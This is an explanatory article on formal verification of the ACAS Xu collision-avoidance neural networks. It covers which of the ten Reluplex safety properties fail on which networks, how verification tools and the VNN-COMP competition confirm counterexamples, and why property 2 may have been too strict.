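# What counterexamples to the safety properties of the ACAS Xu neural networks mean

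## What are the ACAS Xu networks, and what is a property violation?

ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It belongs to the ACAS X (Airborne Collision Avoidance System X) family, a newer generation of the equipment that large airliners already carry. Once a second, the system takes in the position and speed of a nearby aircraft and directs its own aircraft either to carry on or to turn. The reference version of this logic is a very large table of numbers. In the 2010s, researchers trained neural networks to imitate the table using about a thousandth of the storage space. One early prototype, a set of 45 small networks, has become a standard test case for software that proves facts about neural networks.

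Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) began that use in *Reluplex*. They wrote down ten requirements, called properties, and searched for inputs on which the networks broke them. They found such inputs for some of the properties. Later papers often cite these failures as evidence that the networks are unsafe. Whether the networks are unsafe depends on what the table was for, how closely the networks follow it, and how sensible the ten properties were. The networks were also a research prototype, so findings about them don't apply directly to the table-based system.

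### How the system chooses an advisory

The aircraft that carries ACAS Xu is called the ownship, and the aircraft it must avoid is called the intruder. Seven inputs describe their encounter. The units and ranges below come from MathWorks' *Explore ACAS Xu Neural Networks*, a software tutorial that runs all 45 networks.

| Input | Meaning | Unit | Range or values |
|---|---|---|---|
| ρ | distance from ownship to intruder | feet | 0 to 60,760 |
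| θ | direction of the intruder, relative to the ownship's heading | radians | −π to π |
| ψ | heading of the intruder, relative to the ownship's heading | radians | −π to π |
| v_own | speed of the ownship | feet per second | 100 to 1,200 |
| v_int | speed of the intruder | feet per second | 0 to 1,200 |
| τ | time until the aircraft lose vertical separation | seconds | 0, 1, 5, 10, 20, 40, 60, 80, 100 |
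| previous advisory | what the system advised one step earlier | none | one of the five advisories |

Angles are measured counterclockwise, so a positive θ puts the intruder on the left. The two aircraft fly in the same direction when ψ is 0 and in opposite directions when ψ is near π or −π. The largest distance, 60,760 feet, is ten nautical miles.

The output is one of five advisories. Clear of conflict (COC) means no avoiding turn is advised. Weak left and weak right are turns at 1.5 degrees per second, and strong left and strong right are turns at 3 degrees per second. The system computes a score for each of the five and issues the advisory with the lowest score. Katz and colleagues, and nearly everyone who has used the public networks since, follow this convention. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) states the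 same rule with the sign reversed, so that the advisory with the highest score is issued.

The scores matter even when they do not change which advisory ranks best. Because sensors are imperfect, ACAS Xu weights several estimates of the true situation and combines their scores before it picks an advisory. With more than one intruder, it either adds up the scores for each of them or uses the worst case. An inflated score for one advisory can therefore change the decision when a second aircraft is involved.

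### Where the scores come from

A score is an expected cost. The method treats an encounter as a Markov decision process, in which each action leads to possible next situations with known probabilities and each step may carry a cost. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes a large cost for a near mid-air collision, small costs for alerting the pilot, and further costs for reversing or strengthening an advisory. Its worked example concerns climbing and descending, but the horizontal table comes from the same kind of calculation.

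The computer works backwards from the moment of possible collision. Situations in which the aircraft collide get a high cost and the others do not. One step earlier, the cost of an advisory is its own immediate cost plus the average cost of the situations it may lead to, weighted by their probability, on the assumption that the system will choose well from then on:

Q(s, a) = c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · min Q(s′, a′)

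Here s is the current situation, a is the advisory, c is its immediate cost, and P is the probability that situation s′ comes next. The sum is over all possible next situations s′, and the minimum is over the advisories a′ available in s′. Repeating this step fills the table.

Alerts carry a penalty because a system should not always turn away. *Robust Airborne Collision Avoidance through Dynamic Programming* (Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2011) warns that too many alerts lead to less efficient flight, pilots who stop complying, and collisions with a third aircraft. It measures safety by the rate of near mid-air collisions (NMACs), in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

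This calculation has no way to impose a rule such as "never turn for a slow intruder ten miles off". Such a rule holds in the table only if the costs and probabilities happen to produce it. Katz and colleagues applied their ten properties to a finished design, and nothing guaranteed that it would meet them.

### From 2 GB to 45 small networks

The full horizontal table took up hundreds of gigabytes. Its developers reduced it by a factor of 180, to 120 million grid points with five scores each, or 600 million numbers. These still take up more than 2 GB, which is too much for the certified computers on existing aircraft, and certifying new hardware is slow and expensive. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen put the acceptable size at under 120 MB.

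*Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, by Julian, Lopez and colleagues, made the first attempt to replace the table, using a single network with about 600,000 parameters, or 2.4 MB. The network reproduced the table well, but in the later paper's measurements it took about fifty times as long as a table lookup. This is a serious drawback when the system may have to track thirty intruders within a second. The solution was to use 45 small networks, one for each combination of the nine values of τ and the five previous advisories. Those two inputs select the network, and the other five go into it.

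In the notation of Katz and colleagues, N(x,y) is the network for the x-th previous advisory and the y-th value of τ. The previous advisories are ordered COC, weak left, weak right, strong left, strong right, so N(2,9) is used when the previous advisory was weak left and 100 seconds remain until vertical separation is lost. Every network has five outputs, one score per advisory, and six hidden layers of 50 units each, for a total of 300. Each unit is a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A network has 13,305 parameters, and all 45 networks together take about 2.4 MB, consistent with the "less than 3MB" that Katz and colleagues report. The networks in the 2018 paper have 45 units per layer, so its simulation results may not exactly match those of the public set.

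The table holds scores only at its grid points, so for any situation in between, the system uses the scores at the nearest point. A network gives scores for every possible input, including those between grid points, for which nobody computed a right answer.

### What a property is

A property consists of a region of inputs and a condition that the network's five scores must meet everywhere in that region. The region is usually a box, which sets a lower and an upper limit for each of the network's five inputs. The definition also specifies which networks the property applies to.

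The box for Property 2, for example, contains every encounter in which the intruder is at least 55,947.691 feet (about 17 kilometres) away, the ownship flies at 1,145 feet per second or more, and the intruder flies at 60 feet per second or less. The two angles may take any value. The property requires that COC not have the highest of the five scores, which means that "no turn needed" must never rank as the worst advice when the intruder is far away and much slower. Katz and colleagues applied the property to the 36 networks whose previous advisory was a turn.

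Whoever set these odd limits seems to have chosen round numbers in the network's own coordinates. The networks work with rescaled inputs, and the rescaling constants that MathWorks gives turn 55,947.691 feet into 0.6, 1,145 feet per second into 0.45 and 60 feet per second into −0.45. That does not make the box a bad one, but its limits probably do not come from any aviation rule.

Other boxes vary greatly in size. Property 7 covers every permitted input of network N(1,9), while Property 5 covers only inputs where the intruder is 250 to 400 feet away, ahead and to the left, on an almost exactly opposite heading.

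A counterexample is an input in the region for which the network's scores break the condition. One is enough to show that the property fails for that network. Testing inputs one by one can find a counterexample but can't prove that none exists, which Reluplex can do. Fixing which of the 300 units pass their number on and which return zero reduces the network to linear equations, which a standard algorithm called simplex can solve. There are 2^300 such on-off patterns, far too many to check one by one. Reluplex extends simplex so that it can postpone deciding whether most units are on or off, and often it never has to decide.

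The tool's answers sound the wrong way round at first, because the question it receives is whether a violation exists:

- SAT (satisfiable) means that it found a counterexample, so the property fails.
- UNSAT (unsatisfiable) means that no counterexample exists anywhere in the region, so the property holds.
- A timeout means that the search ended without an answer, and the property may hold or fail.

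How often a tool times out depends on the time limit its user sets. Some of the original searches took days, while the competition report *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) gives the same ten properties as a benchmark with a limit of 116 seconds each. A SAT answer is easy to confirm by feeding the input to the network. But as *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) points out, the answer is the same whether the violating inputs make up a tiny part of the box or a sizeable share of it.

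### "Not the best", "the worst" and "above 1500"

Eight of the ten properties concern only which advisory has the lowest score and is therefore chosen. Properties 5, 6, 9 and 10 each name that advisory, property 8 allows either of two, property 7 rules out strong turns, and properties 3 and 4 rule out COC. The other two, properties 1 and 2, apply to the same box of inputs. Property 1 caps the COC score at 1500, and property 2 requires that COC not have the highest score. Neither requires the network to advise COC when the intruder is far away, though a reader could easily think so because *SpecRepair* (2021), a paper on repairing faulty networks, prints them side by side as "safety properties".

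Some invented scores make the difference plain. In the first four rows only the COC score changes.

| COC | Weak left | Weak right | Strong left | Strong right | Advisory issued | COC is not the best | COC is the worst | COC is above 1500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 35 | 50 | 60 | COC | no | no | no |
| 40 | 20 | 35 | 50 | 60 | weak left | yes | no | no |
| 70 | 20 | 35 | 50 | 60 | weak left | yes | yes | no |
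| 1600 | 20 | 35 | 50 | 60 | weak left | yes | yes | yes |
| 1600 | 1700 | 1750 | 1800 | 1900 | COC | no | no | yes |

When the COC score is 40, both properties hold, even though the aircraft turns for an intruder ten miles away. Property 2 fails when the score is 70, and property 1 fails too when it is 1600, but the advisory is weak left in all three cases. In the last row, the system issues COC, which is the advice we would want, but property 1 still fails because every score is high.

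When a network violates property 2, it gives clear-of-conflict the highest score. Because the network advises the action with the lowest score, it must have advised a turn (ties aside). A network that satisfies property 2 may advise the same turn. A violation of property 1 implies nothing about which action the network advised. Property 1's threshold of 1500 is also high, roughly four times the constant of about 374 by which the networks scale their scores.

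Specialists can miss this distinction too. In *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) re-encoded a set of ACAS Xu tables exactly and checked the ten properties on them. They list properties 1 and 2 as failing for some previous advisories. But their encoding keeps only the winning advisory, not the scores. When the winner is a turn, the winner alone doesn't show whether COC came second or last, or whether its score was 40 or 1600. They therefore tested different conditions under those two names from the ones Katz and colleagues wrote down.

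### Why a network might violate a property

One possibility is that the property was too strict. Katz and colleagues came to think this about property 2, which failed on most of the networks they tried. They explain that the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, so an aircraft already turning may be advised to keep turning even when the intruder is far away. They judged this acceptable. Designers have a reason to want some bias of this kind, because a system that drops an alert too early may have to raise it again moments later.

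A violation may also be a compression error, in which the network advises something its source table does not. Katz and colleagues report one for property 8, which says that after a weak left advisory, with plenty of time before vertical separation is lost, the network must advise either COC or weak left again. The network and the table disagreed on their counterexample, a discrepancy that simulations had already shown, and the team planned to retrain the network. Compression errors are more likely in the lower ranks, which a condition such as "COC must not come last" depends on, because training put most weight on keeping the table's best advisory and little on the order of the rest. In the first, single network, the best advisory differed from the table's in 2.07% of the table's states, while the full ranking of the five advisories differed in 37.94%.

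Alternatively, the unwanted behaviour may already be in the table, in which case a perfect copy would also violate the property. Boniol and colleagues found table entries that break properties 5 and 7 for some previous advisories. Those two properties depend only on the winning advisory, so the lost scores don't affect the result. Their tables are not the one the networks copied (they hold about 450 million states in all, against 120 million), so the finding shows that this explanation is possible but doesn't confirm it for any particular counterexample. Boniol and colleagues also ask whether the table or the properties should be the ground truth. The question is reasonable because an advisory can look wrong in a single snapshot and still be the right choice for minimising expected cost.

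These explanations can overlap. Compression errors and faults in the table explain where a behaviour came from, while calling a property too strict is a judgement on whether the behaviour was wrong. Suppose that after a weak left advisory the table ranks COC last in some patch of distant encounters, and the network extends that patch slightly. A counterexample inside the original patch is inherited from the table, and one just outside it is a compression error. If the designers meant the aircraft to hold its turn in all of these encounters, the property was too strict in both cases. Comparing the network's outputs with the table can separate inherited behaviour from compression errors, but it can't establish what the designers should have wanted.

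A poorly chosen property can also hold, in which case no counterexample draws attention to the problem. Property 3 covers an intruder straight ahead, 1,500 to 1,800 feet away and flying towards the ownship, and rules out COC. Katz and colleagues proved it for all 42 networks on which they tested it. However, the property covers only speeds of at least 980 feet per second for the ownship and 960 for the intruder, so the two aircraft meet in less than a second. Even a strong turn that began at once would move the ownship only about 22 feet to the side in that time. If the aircraft are already at the same height, they pass well within 500 feet of each other whatever the network advises. The property also accepts a turn in either direction, so the proof, though correct, offers very little assurance about safety at close range.

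### Danger is a separate question

All ten properties are open-loop, meaning that each concerns a single output for a single input. A flight is closed-loop, because the aircraft acts on the advisory, the geometry changes, and the system decides again a second later. If the advisory has changed, the system usually uses a different network for the next decision, since the previous advisory is one of the inputs that select the network. A bad advisory may therefore last only one second and do no harm, while a series of advisories that each look reasonable may still end in an NMAC.

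A departure from the table doesn't necessarily make flight more dangerous, either. In 1.5 million simulated encounters, the single network that changed the best advisory in 2.07% of states had an NMAC probability of 1.27 in 10,000, against 1.55 in 10,000 for the table it was copying. Its developers suggest that a smooth function sometimes fills the space between grid points better than the nearest-point rule does. Such an average can still hide a small region where the network does much worse, and tools like Reluplex are designed to find such regions. But Reluplex examines one decision at a time. Katz and colleagues left for future work whether an aircraft that follows the networks' advice from one second to the next avoids the collision.

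## Which properties are violated, and how sure are the results?

As of 2026, five of the ten properties (2, 3, 4, 7 and 8) are known to fail on at least one network. The other five hold on every network in the standard set of checks. Katz and colleagues reported failures only for properties 2 and 8. The list has grown, although the networks are unchanged, because later tools finished the searches on which Reluplex ran out of time and researchers now check some properties on more networks.

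The latest complete set of answers comes from the yearly competition for neural network verifiers. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how thirteen tools did on 186 ACAS Xu questions, each pairing one property with one network. Three tools answered all 186.

| Property | Meaning in words | Networks tested in 2017 | Result in 2017 | Result in 2026 |
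|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intruder distant and much slower: the COC score is at most 1500 | all 45 | held on 41, timed out on 4 | holds on all 45 |
| 2 | Same encounters: COC is not the worst advisory | 36 (previous advisory a turn) | failed on 35, held on 1 | fails on 34 of the 36, and on 5 of the other 9 |
| 3 | Intruder close, straight ahead and oncoming: the advisory is not COC | 42 (all but N(1,7), N(1,8), N(1,9)) | held on all 42 | holds on the same 42, fails on the other 3 |
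| 4 | Intruder close, straight ahead, flying the same way but slower: the advisory is not COC | the same 42 | held on all 42 | holds on the same 42, fails on the other 3 |
| 5 | Intruder very close on the left, on a nearly opposite heading: strong right | N(1,1) | held | holds |
| 6 | Intruder at least 12,000 feet away and well off the nose, on a nearly opposite heading: COC | N(1,1) | held | holds |
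| 7 | 100 seconds until vertical separation is lost: never a strong turn | N(1,9) | timed out | fails |
| 8 | 100 seconds left, previous advisory weak left, intruder behind on a similar heading: weak left or COC | N(2,9) | failed | fails |
| 9 | Previous advisory weak right, slow intruder nearby, ahead and to the right: strong left | N(3,3) | held | holds |
| 10 | Intruder at least 36,000 feet away on the left, on a nearly opposite heading: COC | N(4,5) | held | holds |

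For properties 1 to 4, the 2026 results by network are as follows.

| Previous advisory | Property 1 fails on | Property 2 fails on | Properties 3 and 4 fail on |
|---|---|---|---|
| COC | none | N(1,2) to N(1,6) | N(1,7), N(1,8), N(1,9) |
| weak left | none | all nine | none |
| weak right | none | all except N(3,3) | none |
| strong left | none | all except N(4,2) | none |
| strong right | none | all nine | none |

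The competition's results number the questions but don't name the networks. The network names above are based on the assumption that the questions are in order: property 1 on N(1,1) to N(5,9), then properties 2, 3 and 4 in the same way, then properties 5 to 10. Results that name their networks support this order. *NNV* (2020), a paper on another verification tool, reports violations of property 4 on N(1,7), N(1,8) and N(1,9), the same networks that the assumed order gives.

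Properties 5 to 10 each concern a single network, so a "holds" in those rows doesn't cover the other 44 networks. Katz and colleagues write in their introduction that they proved the system always advises COC when the intruder is far enough away. That claim rests on properties 6 and 10, which cover only N(1,1) and N(4,5), and only intruders on a nearly opposite heading. Results for the same network can also differ between boxes. N(4,5) always ranks COC best for a distant intruder on the left that flies at 600 feet per second or more (property 10), but it ranks COC worst for some distant intruder at 60 feet per second or less (property 2). The two boxes don't overlap, so both results are correct.

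### How later tools settled the timeouts

Reluplex did not settle property 1 on four networks or property 7 on N(1,9). It is a complete method, so it would always reach an answer given unlimited time and exact arithmetic, but the searches were very slow. The 41 finished proofs of property 1 took 394,517 seconds in total, an average of more than two and a half hours per network.

Many later tools use bounds instead of solving for exact values. In *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals*, Wang, Pei and colleagues explain the idea with a toy network that their tool, ReluVal, could check. Its inputs are a distance x between 4 and 6 and an angle y between 1 and 5. One hidden unit computes 2x + 3y, another computes x + y, and the output is the first minus the second. The task is to prove that the output never exceeds 20.

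The simplest approach passes ranges through the network. The first unit, 2x + 3y, lies between 11 and 27, and the second, x + y, lies between 5 and 11, so their difference, the output, lies between 0 and 22. This range is too wide to prove the property. It also includes values the output can't reach, because an output of 22 would need x = 6 and y = 5 in the first unit and x = 4 and y = 1 in the second, and both units receive the same x and y. ReluVal therefore keeps the formulas for as long as it can. The output is then (2x + 3y) − (x + y) = x + 2y, which lies between 6 and 16, so the property holds.

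The formulas stop working at a ReLU whose input may be either positive or negative. ReluVal then falls back on plain ranges, and if these are too loose, it splits the input box in half and tries each half. In the toy example, halving the range of y narrows even the simple bound to between 2 and 20, which is just enough. This approach suits ACAS Xu networks because they have only five inputs. The best tools in the 2026 competition also combine bounds with splitting, but they use tighter bounds and run on graphics processors.

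Wang and colleagues report that within four hours ReluVal proved a property on which Reluplex had timed out after more than five days. This was probably property 1, since the only other property with a timeout, property 7, is false. By 2026, PyRAT, one of the three tools with a perfect score, could prove property 1 on each of the 45 networks in under three seconds.

Property 7 is violated. Six of the thirteen tools found a permitted input to N(1,9) for which a strong turn has the lowest score. The fastest, α,β-CROWN, took 0.37 seconds and the slowest about eight. Several current tools can be this fast because they first run a quick search for a counterexample, by sampling inputs or following the network's gradients, and attempt a proof only if the search fails. The other seven tools found no valid counterexample. The competition doesn't examine whether the source table also advises a strong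 turn at such inputs.

### Did property 2 fail on 35 networks or 34?

Every proof from 2017 has held up, but the count of property 2 violations was slightly too high. Katz and colleagues reported 35 violations and one proof among their 36 networks, but did not name the network that passed. In the 2026 results, two of the 36 pass, N(3,3) and N(4,2).

A different method also supports the result for N(3,3). Antal, Masara and Ábrahám (2023), in *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation*, track the exact set of scores that a network can produce. Whenever a unit could be either on or off, their method splits the set in two and follows both parts, so the number of sets can grow exponentially. For the networks from N(2,1) to N(3,6), they found that property 2 holds on N(3,3) and fails on the others, except for N(2,9), where they have no exact result.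 The 2026 competition results include a violation on N(2,9).

The evidence for N(4,2) comes only from the competition, but it is strong. Six tools proved that the property holds, and none produced a valid counterexample. The correct count is therefore probably 34 of 36, not 35. The difference could come from a rounding error in Reluplex, a small change introduced in converting the networks and properties to the competition's file formats, or a miscount. Katz and colleagues describe how to check a counterexample, but they don't report doing so for all 35. Their broader finding, that property 2 fails on nearly every network they tried, still holds.

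### Why the competition reports more violations

In 2017, Katz and colleagues checked 171 pairs of a property and a network and found 36 violations. The 2026 competition covered 186 pairs, and 47 violations were found. The 15 extra pairs are ones that Katz and colleagues left out: property 2 on the nine networks whose previous advisory is COC, and properties 3 and 4 on N(1,7), N(1,8) and N(1,9). According to Ladner and colleagues, the competition follows later work by Katz and colleagues, who checked properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks.

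Eleven of these 15 additional questions turn out to be violations:

- Property 2 fails on N(1,2), N(1,3), N(1,4), N(1,5) and N(1,6), and holds on N(1,1), N(1,7), N(1,8) and N(1,9).
- Property 3 fails on N(1,7), N(1,8) and N(1,9).
- Property 4 fails on the same three networks.

Together with the violation of property 7, this makes twelve new violations. One earlier violation, for N(4,2), is no longer counted, so the total rises by eleven, from 36 to 47.

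None of the eleven contradicts the 2017 paper, which never said that the properties held on those networks. Reluplex itself finds the violations of property 4. In the comparison in *NNV*, it took between one and three seconds on each of the three networks that violate property 4, and 1,291 seconds to prove that the property holds on N(1,1). The three violations of property 3 reported in 2026 also appear in *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024).

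Both "property 3 holds" and "property 3 fails" are therefore correct, as long as one names the networks. Without the names, a reader who finds "property 3: violated" in a competition report may conclude that someone has refuted the original proof. On the three networks where the property fails, the previous advisory is COC and at least 60 seconds remain until the aircraft lose vertical separation. A verifier cannot determine whether the property makes sense under those conditions.

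The five added violations of property 2 were harder to find than most of the others. The tool n2v found none of them, although it found nearly all of the violations on networks where the previous advisory is a turn, usually in a fraction of a second. On N(1,5), the tool nnenum lost points for a wrong or unsupported answer, while seven other tools supplied valid counterexamples.

### Tests beyond the original ten

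Wang and colleagues tested 15 properties with ReluVal, ten from the 2017 paper and five new. They write that the tool provides "formal guarantees for all 15 properties". ReluVal ends with either a proof or a violating input, and the phrase must cover both outcomes, because the 15 include properties 2, 7 and 8, which have counterexamples. The competition uses only the original ten properties, so its results don't cover the five new ones.

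The same paper suggests that an enemy aircraft could exploit a violation by approaching at exactly the angle that makes the network turn the wrong way. It also describes ACAS Xu as a neural-network system due to be installed in more than 30,000 aircraft, but the 45 networks that ReluVal checked are only the research prototype.

Katz and colleagues also tested local robustness. They picked five arbitrary inputs to one network and checked whether the advisory stays the same when every input value shifts by at most δ. At three of the five points, it stayed the same for every δ they tried, up to 0.1. At the other two, a shift of 0.05 or less was enough to change it. Such a change may not be a fault, because any system that sometimes advises a turn and sometimes doesn't must switch somewhere, and a point close to the switch will fail this test for a large enough δ.

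The 2026 competition introduced two more sets of ACAS Xu questions, with 50 in each. All 50 in the "monotonic" set are violations, as are four in the "isomorphic" set. Ladner and colleagues had not received a description of either set when they wrote their report. Without one, the counts don't show whether the behaviour is unsafe or merely uneven.

### How to confirm a counterexample

A claimed counterexample consists of five numbers and the name of a network. Anyone can check it by confirming that the numbers lie inside the property's box, running them through the network to get the five scores, and seeing whether the scores break the property's condition. The check doesn't depend on how the tool found the input, so even a badly flawed tool can supply convincing evidence of a violation.

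The check matters because verifiers usually calculate with floating-point numbers, which keep only a limited number of digits. A single run of Reluplex may need millions of pivots, and each one can add a tiny rounding error. A pivot is the basic step of the simplex method, in which the solver rewrites its equations by multiplying and dividing their coefficients. Exact fractions would avoid rounding, but Katz and colleagues estimate that using them would take at least ten times as long.

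Such an error usually makes no difference because the scores are far enough apart, but it can reverse the answer near a tie. Suppose the true scores at some input are 20.000001 for COC and 20.000003 for strong left, and the other three are lower. COC is then second worst, so property 2 holds at that input. A solver that overestimates the COC score by 0.000005 will rank COC worst and return a violation that doesn't exist. Exact ties cause a separate problem, because the equations that Katz and colleagues describe use only "at most" and "at least". A search for inputs where COC scores at least as high as every other advisory would therefore also accept a tie.

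Reluplex had several safeguards against rounding. It tried to avoid pivots that divide by extremely small numbers, since these magnify errors. After every 5,000 pivots it also measured how far its current values had drifted from the original equations. At any moment, simplex expresses some of its variables in terms of the rest. Reluplex put its current values into the original, unrounded set of equations and added up the differences:

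error = Σᵢ | α(xᵢ) − Σⱼ Tᵢⱼ · α(xⱼ) |

Here α(x) is the current value of a variable, T holds the coefficients of the original equations, i runs over the variables that those equations define, and j runs over the variables that define them. If the total exceeded 10⁻⁶, Reluplex rebuilt its current equations from the original ones with far fewer pivots, which left less room for error. Most experiments needed two or fewer such repairs. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this increases confidence but does not guarantee a correct answer. They leave for future work replaying the results in exact arithmetic and producing proofs that a separate program could check.

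### How the competition checks counterexamples

When tools in the competition disagree, the one that reports a violation must prove it with an input that produces the violation. The organisers compute the network's scores for that input themselves and ignore any submitted with it. A tool gains 10 points for a correct answer, loses 150 for a wrong one, and loses none for "unknown", which discourages guessing.

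Earlier editions accepted a counterexample that missed the property's limits by a small fixed margin. This was meant to allow for rounding, but as Ladner and colleagues explain, it also changed the question. An input slightly outside the box could count as a violation even when the property held everywhere inside, so that a correct proof and an accepted counterexample could exist side by side. The 2026 rules allow no margin on the inputs. The organisers run each input in one fixed software environment and sort the result into one of three grades:

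- If the scores break the property exactly, the counterexample is correct, and tools that claimed a proof lose points.
- If they break it only when one allows a margin of 10⁻⁴ on the scores, the tool keeps its full points, but the result doesn't count against tools that claimed a proof.
- Otherwise the answer is incorrect.

In the ACAS Xu results, the tool ACT received penalties on properties 5, 9 and 10, all of which hold. A tool can be penalized on a property that holds only if it claims a violation without giving a valid counterexample. Anyone who relied on ACT alone might therefore have wrongly added three properties to the list of failures. Agate's 46 penalties, by contrast, were all on questions where a violation does exist. It received them because a late bug corrupted the counterexamples it wrote out.

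These rules leave a small uncertainty. The organisers' own run of the network also uses floating-point numbers, so a different version of the software could give a slightly different score and move an input very close to a tie from one grade to another. This is a minor worry for the 47 ACAS Xu violations because five tools earned credit for a counterexample to every one of them, although the score table doesn't separate exact counterexamples from those that needed the margin.

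Proofs are harder to confirm than violations. A reader can check a violation by running five numbers through the network. A tool that reports "holds" supplies nothing comparable, and a rounding error may have led it to discard the part of the box that contains a counterexample. The evidence for the 139 proofs is therefore that five tools each proved all 139. The five don't all work in the same way. For example, nnenum relies on exact sets like those of Antal and colleagues, while PyRAT relies on approximate bounds. But some of them share techniques, and a common mistake is possible in principle. Ladner and colleagues propose, as a longer-term goal, requiring tools to submit a checkable proof whenever they report that a property holds.

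## Which violations came from a property that was too strict?

Property 2 is the main candidate for being too strict. It forbids COC from having the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower. Katz and colleagues accepted violations of it because the networks tend to repeat the previous advisory.

That tendency explains why COC is not the best advisory, but property 2 fails only when COC is the worst. If the previous advisory was "weak left" and COC ranks last, the network ranks even a strong right turn above flying straight on. A bias towards repeating "weak left" does not obviously explain that ranking.

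### Why the system holds on to an advisory

The table takes the previous advisory as an input, so the same geometry can get different scores depending on what the system advised a second ago. Some invented penalties show how this leads to persistence. Suppose one more second of turning carries a penalty of 1, starting a new alert carries a penalty of 20, and there is a 10% chance that the encounter will require a turn later.

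If the aircraft is already turning, continuing to turn carries a penalty of 1. Stopping carries an average penalty of 2, because one time in ten the system has to start the turn again, which adds a penalty of 20. Continuing is therefore better. If the aircraft is flying straight, waiting also carries an average penalty of 2, but turning now carries a penalty of 21, so waiting is better. The two aircraft face the same danger but get different advice. Similarly, a thermostat that turns the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21 may have it on or off at 20, depending on whether it was already on.

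Designers want to penalize changes of advice because the system's estimates of position and speed are noisy. Without a penalty, the system could change its advice every second near the boundary between turning and not turning. Julian and colleagues count two kinds of unwanted change in their simulations. In a reversal, the system changes the direction of the turn. In a split alert, it declares the aircraft clear of conflict and then has to order a turn again. An earlier version of the table led to so many split alerts that its scores needed changing. With the updated table, the system still split alerts in 9.7% of 10 million simulated encounters and reversed direction in 2.7%.

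Two of the remedies make the system less likely to choose COC after a turn. In the first, the onboard system adjusts the scores before using them, worsening those of COC and both weak turns after a strong turn. In the second, the table itself gives COC an extra penalty if the previous advisory was a turn and the aircraft would pass within 4,000 feet of each other by flying straight on. This penalty is meant to stop the system from ending an alert while the aircraft are still on course for a collision.

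### From "not the best" to "the worst"

The penalty on COC could have an effect that a general bias can't. Julian and colleagues plot the COC scores for an intruder that crosses the ownship's path at right angles. With the sign reversed so that lower scores are better, COC scores about 0 far from the ownship where the penalty does not apply, and at least 15 where it does.

In the table below, the previous advisory is weak left. All the costs are invented except the 15.

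| Advisory | Cost of turning | With 3 added for any change | With 15 more added to COC |
|---|---|---|---|
| COC | 0 | 3 | 18 |
| Weak left | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Weak right | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Strong left | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Strong right | 2 | 5 | 5 |

A bias towards the previous advisory penalizes every change, including a change to the opposite turn, so it moves COC from first place to second. COC falls to last place only when a penalty applies to COC alone.

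The bias that Katz and colleagues describe would better explain violations of a different property. Wang and colleagues added property 12, which requires COC to have the best score when the intruder is distant and much slower. A system that tends to keep advising a turn will naturally violate it.

The penalty is therefore a more convincing explanation of the property 2 failures than the bias alone, but it remains an inference, since Julian and colleagues discuss the penalty as an obstacle to training, not as a cause of counterexamples. The explanation also depends on how the team trained the public networks. In the 2018 work, the first set of small networks learned scores that included the penalty. For later sets, the team removed the penalty from the training scores and added it back by formula after the network had run. Networks trained that way would not contain the penalty, so it could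 not explain their failures. The public networks are older than the 2018 paper, which makes the first method more likely but not certain.

The pattern of failures gives mixed support. Julian and colleagues state a penalty rule that depends on the previous advisory and the horizontal paths, but not on τ. This fits the results after weak left and strong right, where property 2 fails at all nine values of τ.

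The two networks that pass, N(3,3) and N(4,2), are harder to explain. Reflecting an encounter from left to right turns "weak left" into "weak right" but leaves the box of property 2 unchanged, because the box allows every angle. If the costs treat left and right alike and the networks copy the table faithfully, N(2,3) and N(3,3) should both pass or both fail. But the property fails on N(2,3) and holds on N(3,3). It also fails on N(5,2) and holds on its mirror image, N(4,2). These differences probably come from training and not from anything the designers intended.

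### Where a turn could make sense

The penalty can apply in only a small part of property 2's box. Suppose that the intruder hovers in place somewhere ahead. If the ownship flies straight on, it will pass the intruder at a distance of

d = ρ · |sin θ|

At 55,948 feet, the shortest distance in the box, d is below 4,000 feet only when the intruder is within 4.1 degrees of the ownship's nose. An intruder moving at 60 feet per second, the highest speed in the box, can shift this range by up to 3 degrees either way. The penalty therefore applies only when the intruder is within about 7 degrees of the nose. If the intruder is in any other direction and both aircraft fly straight, they will stay more than 4,000 feet apart. An intruder behind the ownship can't catch up because it is at least 19 times slower.

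This explanation can be tested. If the penalty caused the failures, most of the violating inputs should lie in this narrow cone, with some just outside it because a network can't copy a sharp jump exactly. Violations with the intruder off to the side or behind would need another explanation. Property 2 doesn't seem too strict in those directions, because flying straight on is plainly a good choice there and the property requires only that it not be ranked worst.

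Even inside the cone, there is plenty of time. If the intruder approaches head-on at 60 feet per second and the ownship flies at its top speed of 1,200, the gap closes at 1,260 feet per second, and

55,948 / 1,260 ≈ 44 seconds

so the aircraft are at least 44 seconds from contact. Take an ownship that flies at 1,200 feet per second straight towards a hovering intruder at this distance. A weak turn that starts at once and lasts about 3 seconds is enough to miss it by 4,000 feet. If the system waits until the intruder is only 20 seconds away, it needs a weak turn of about 8 seconds for the same margin. Turning early is cheap, and waiting is safe.

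A designer could reasonably accept either choice. When the intruder is straight ahead, a turn in either direction increases the distance at which the aircraft pass, so it isn't absurd to rank even "strong right" above COC for a moment. But one second of COC adds very little danger when more than 40 seconds remain to act. If COC ranks last here, the likely reason is a rule against ending alerts early. The verdict of Katz and colleagues is therefore sensible for encounters in the cone, although their stated reason is incomplete.

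### When the previous advisory was COC

Property 2 fails on N(1,2) to N(1,6), five of the nine networks whose previous advisory was COC. A bias towards repeating the previous advisory can't explain these failures, because it would favour COC. Nor can the COC penalty, which applies only after a turn.

Katz and colleagues did not test property 2 on the networks for aircraft that are not already turning. In hindsight this choice is puzzling, because if an aircraft that is already turning has good reason to continue, those networks are the natural ones to hold to the property.

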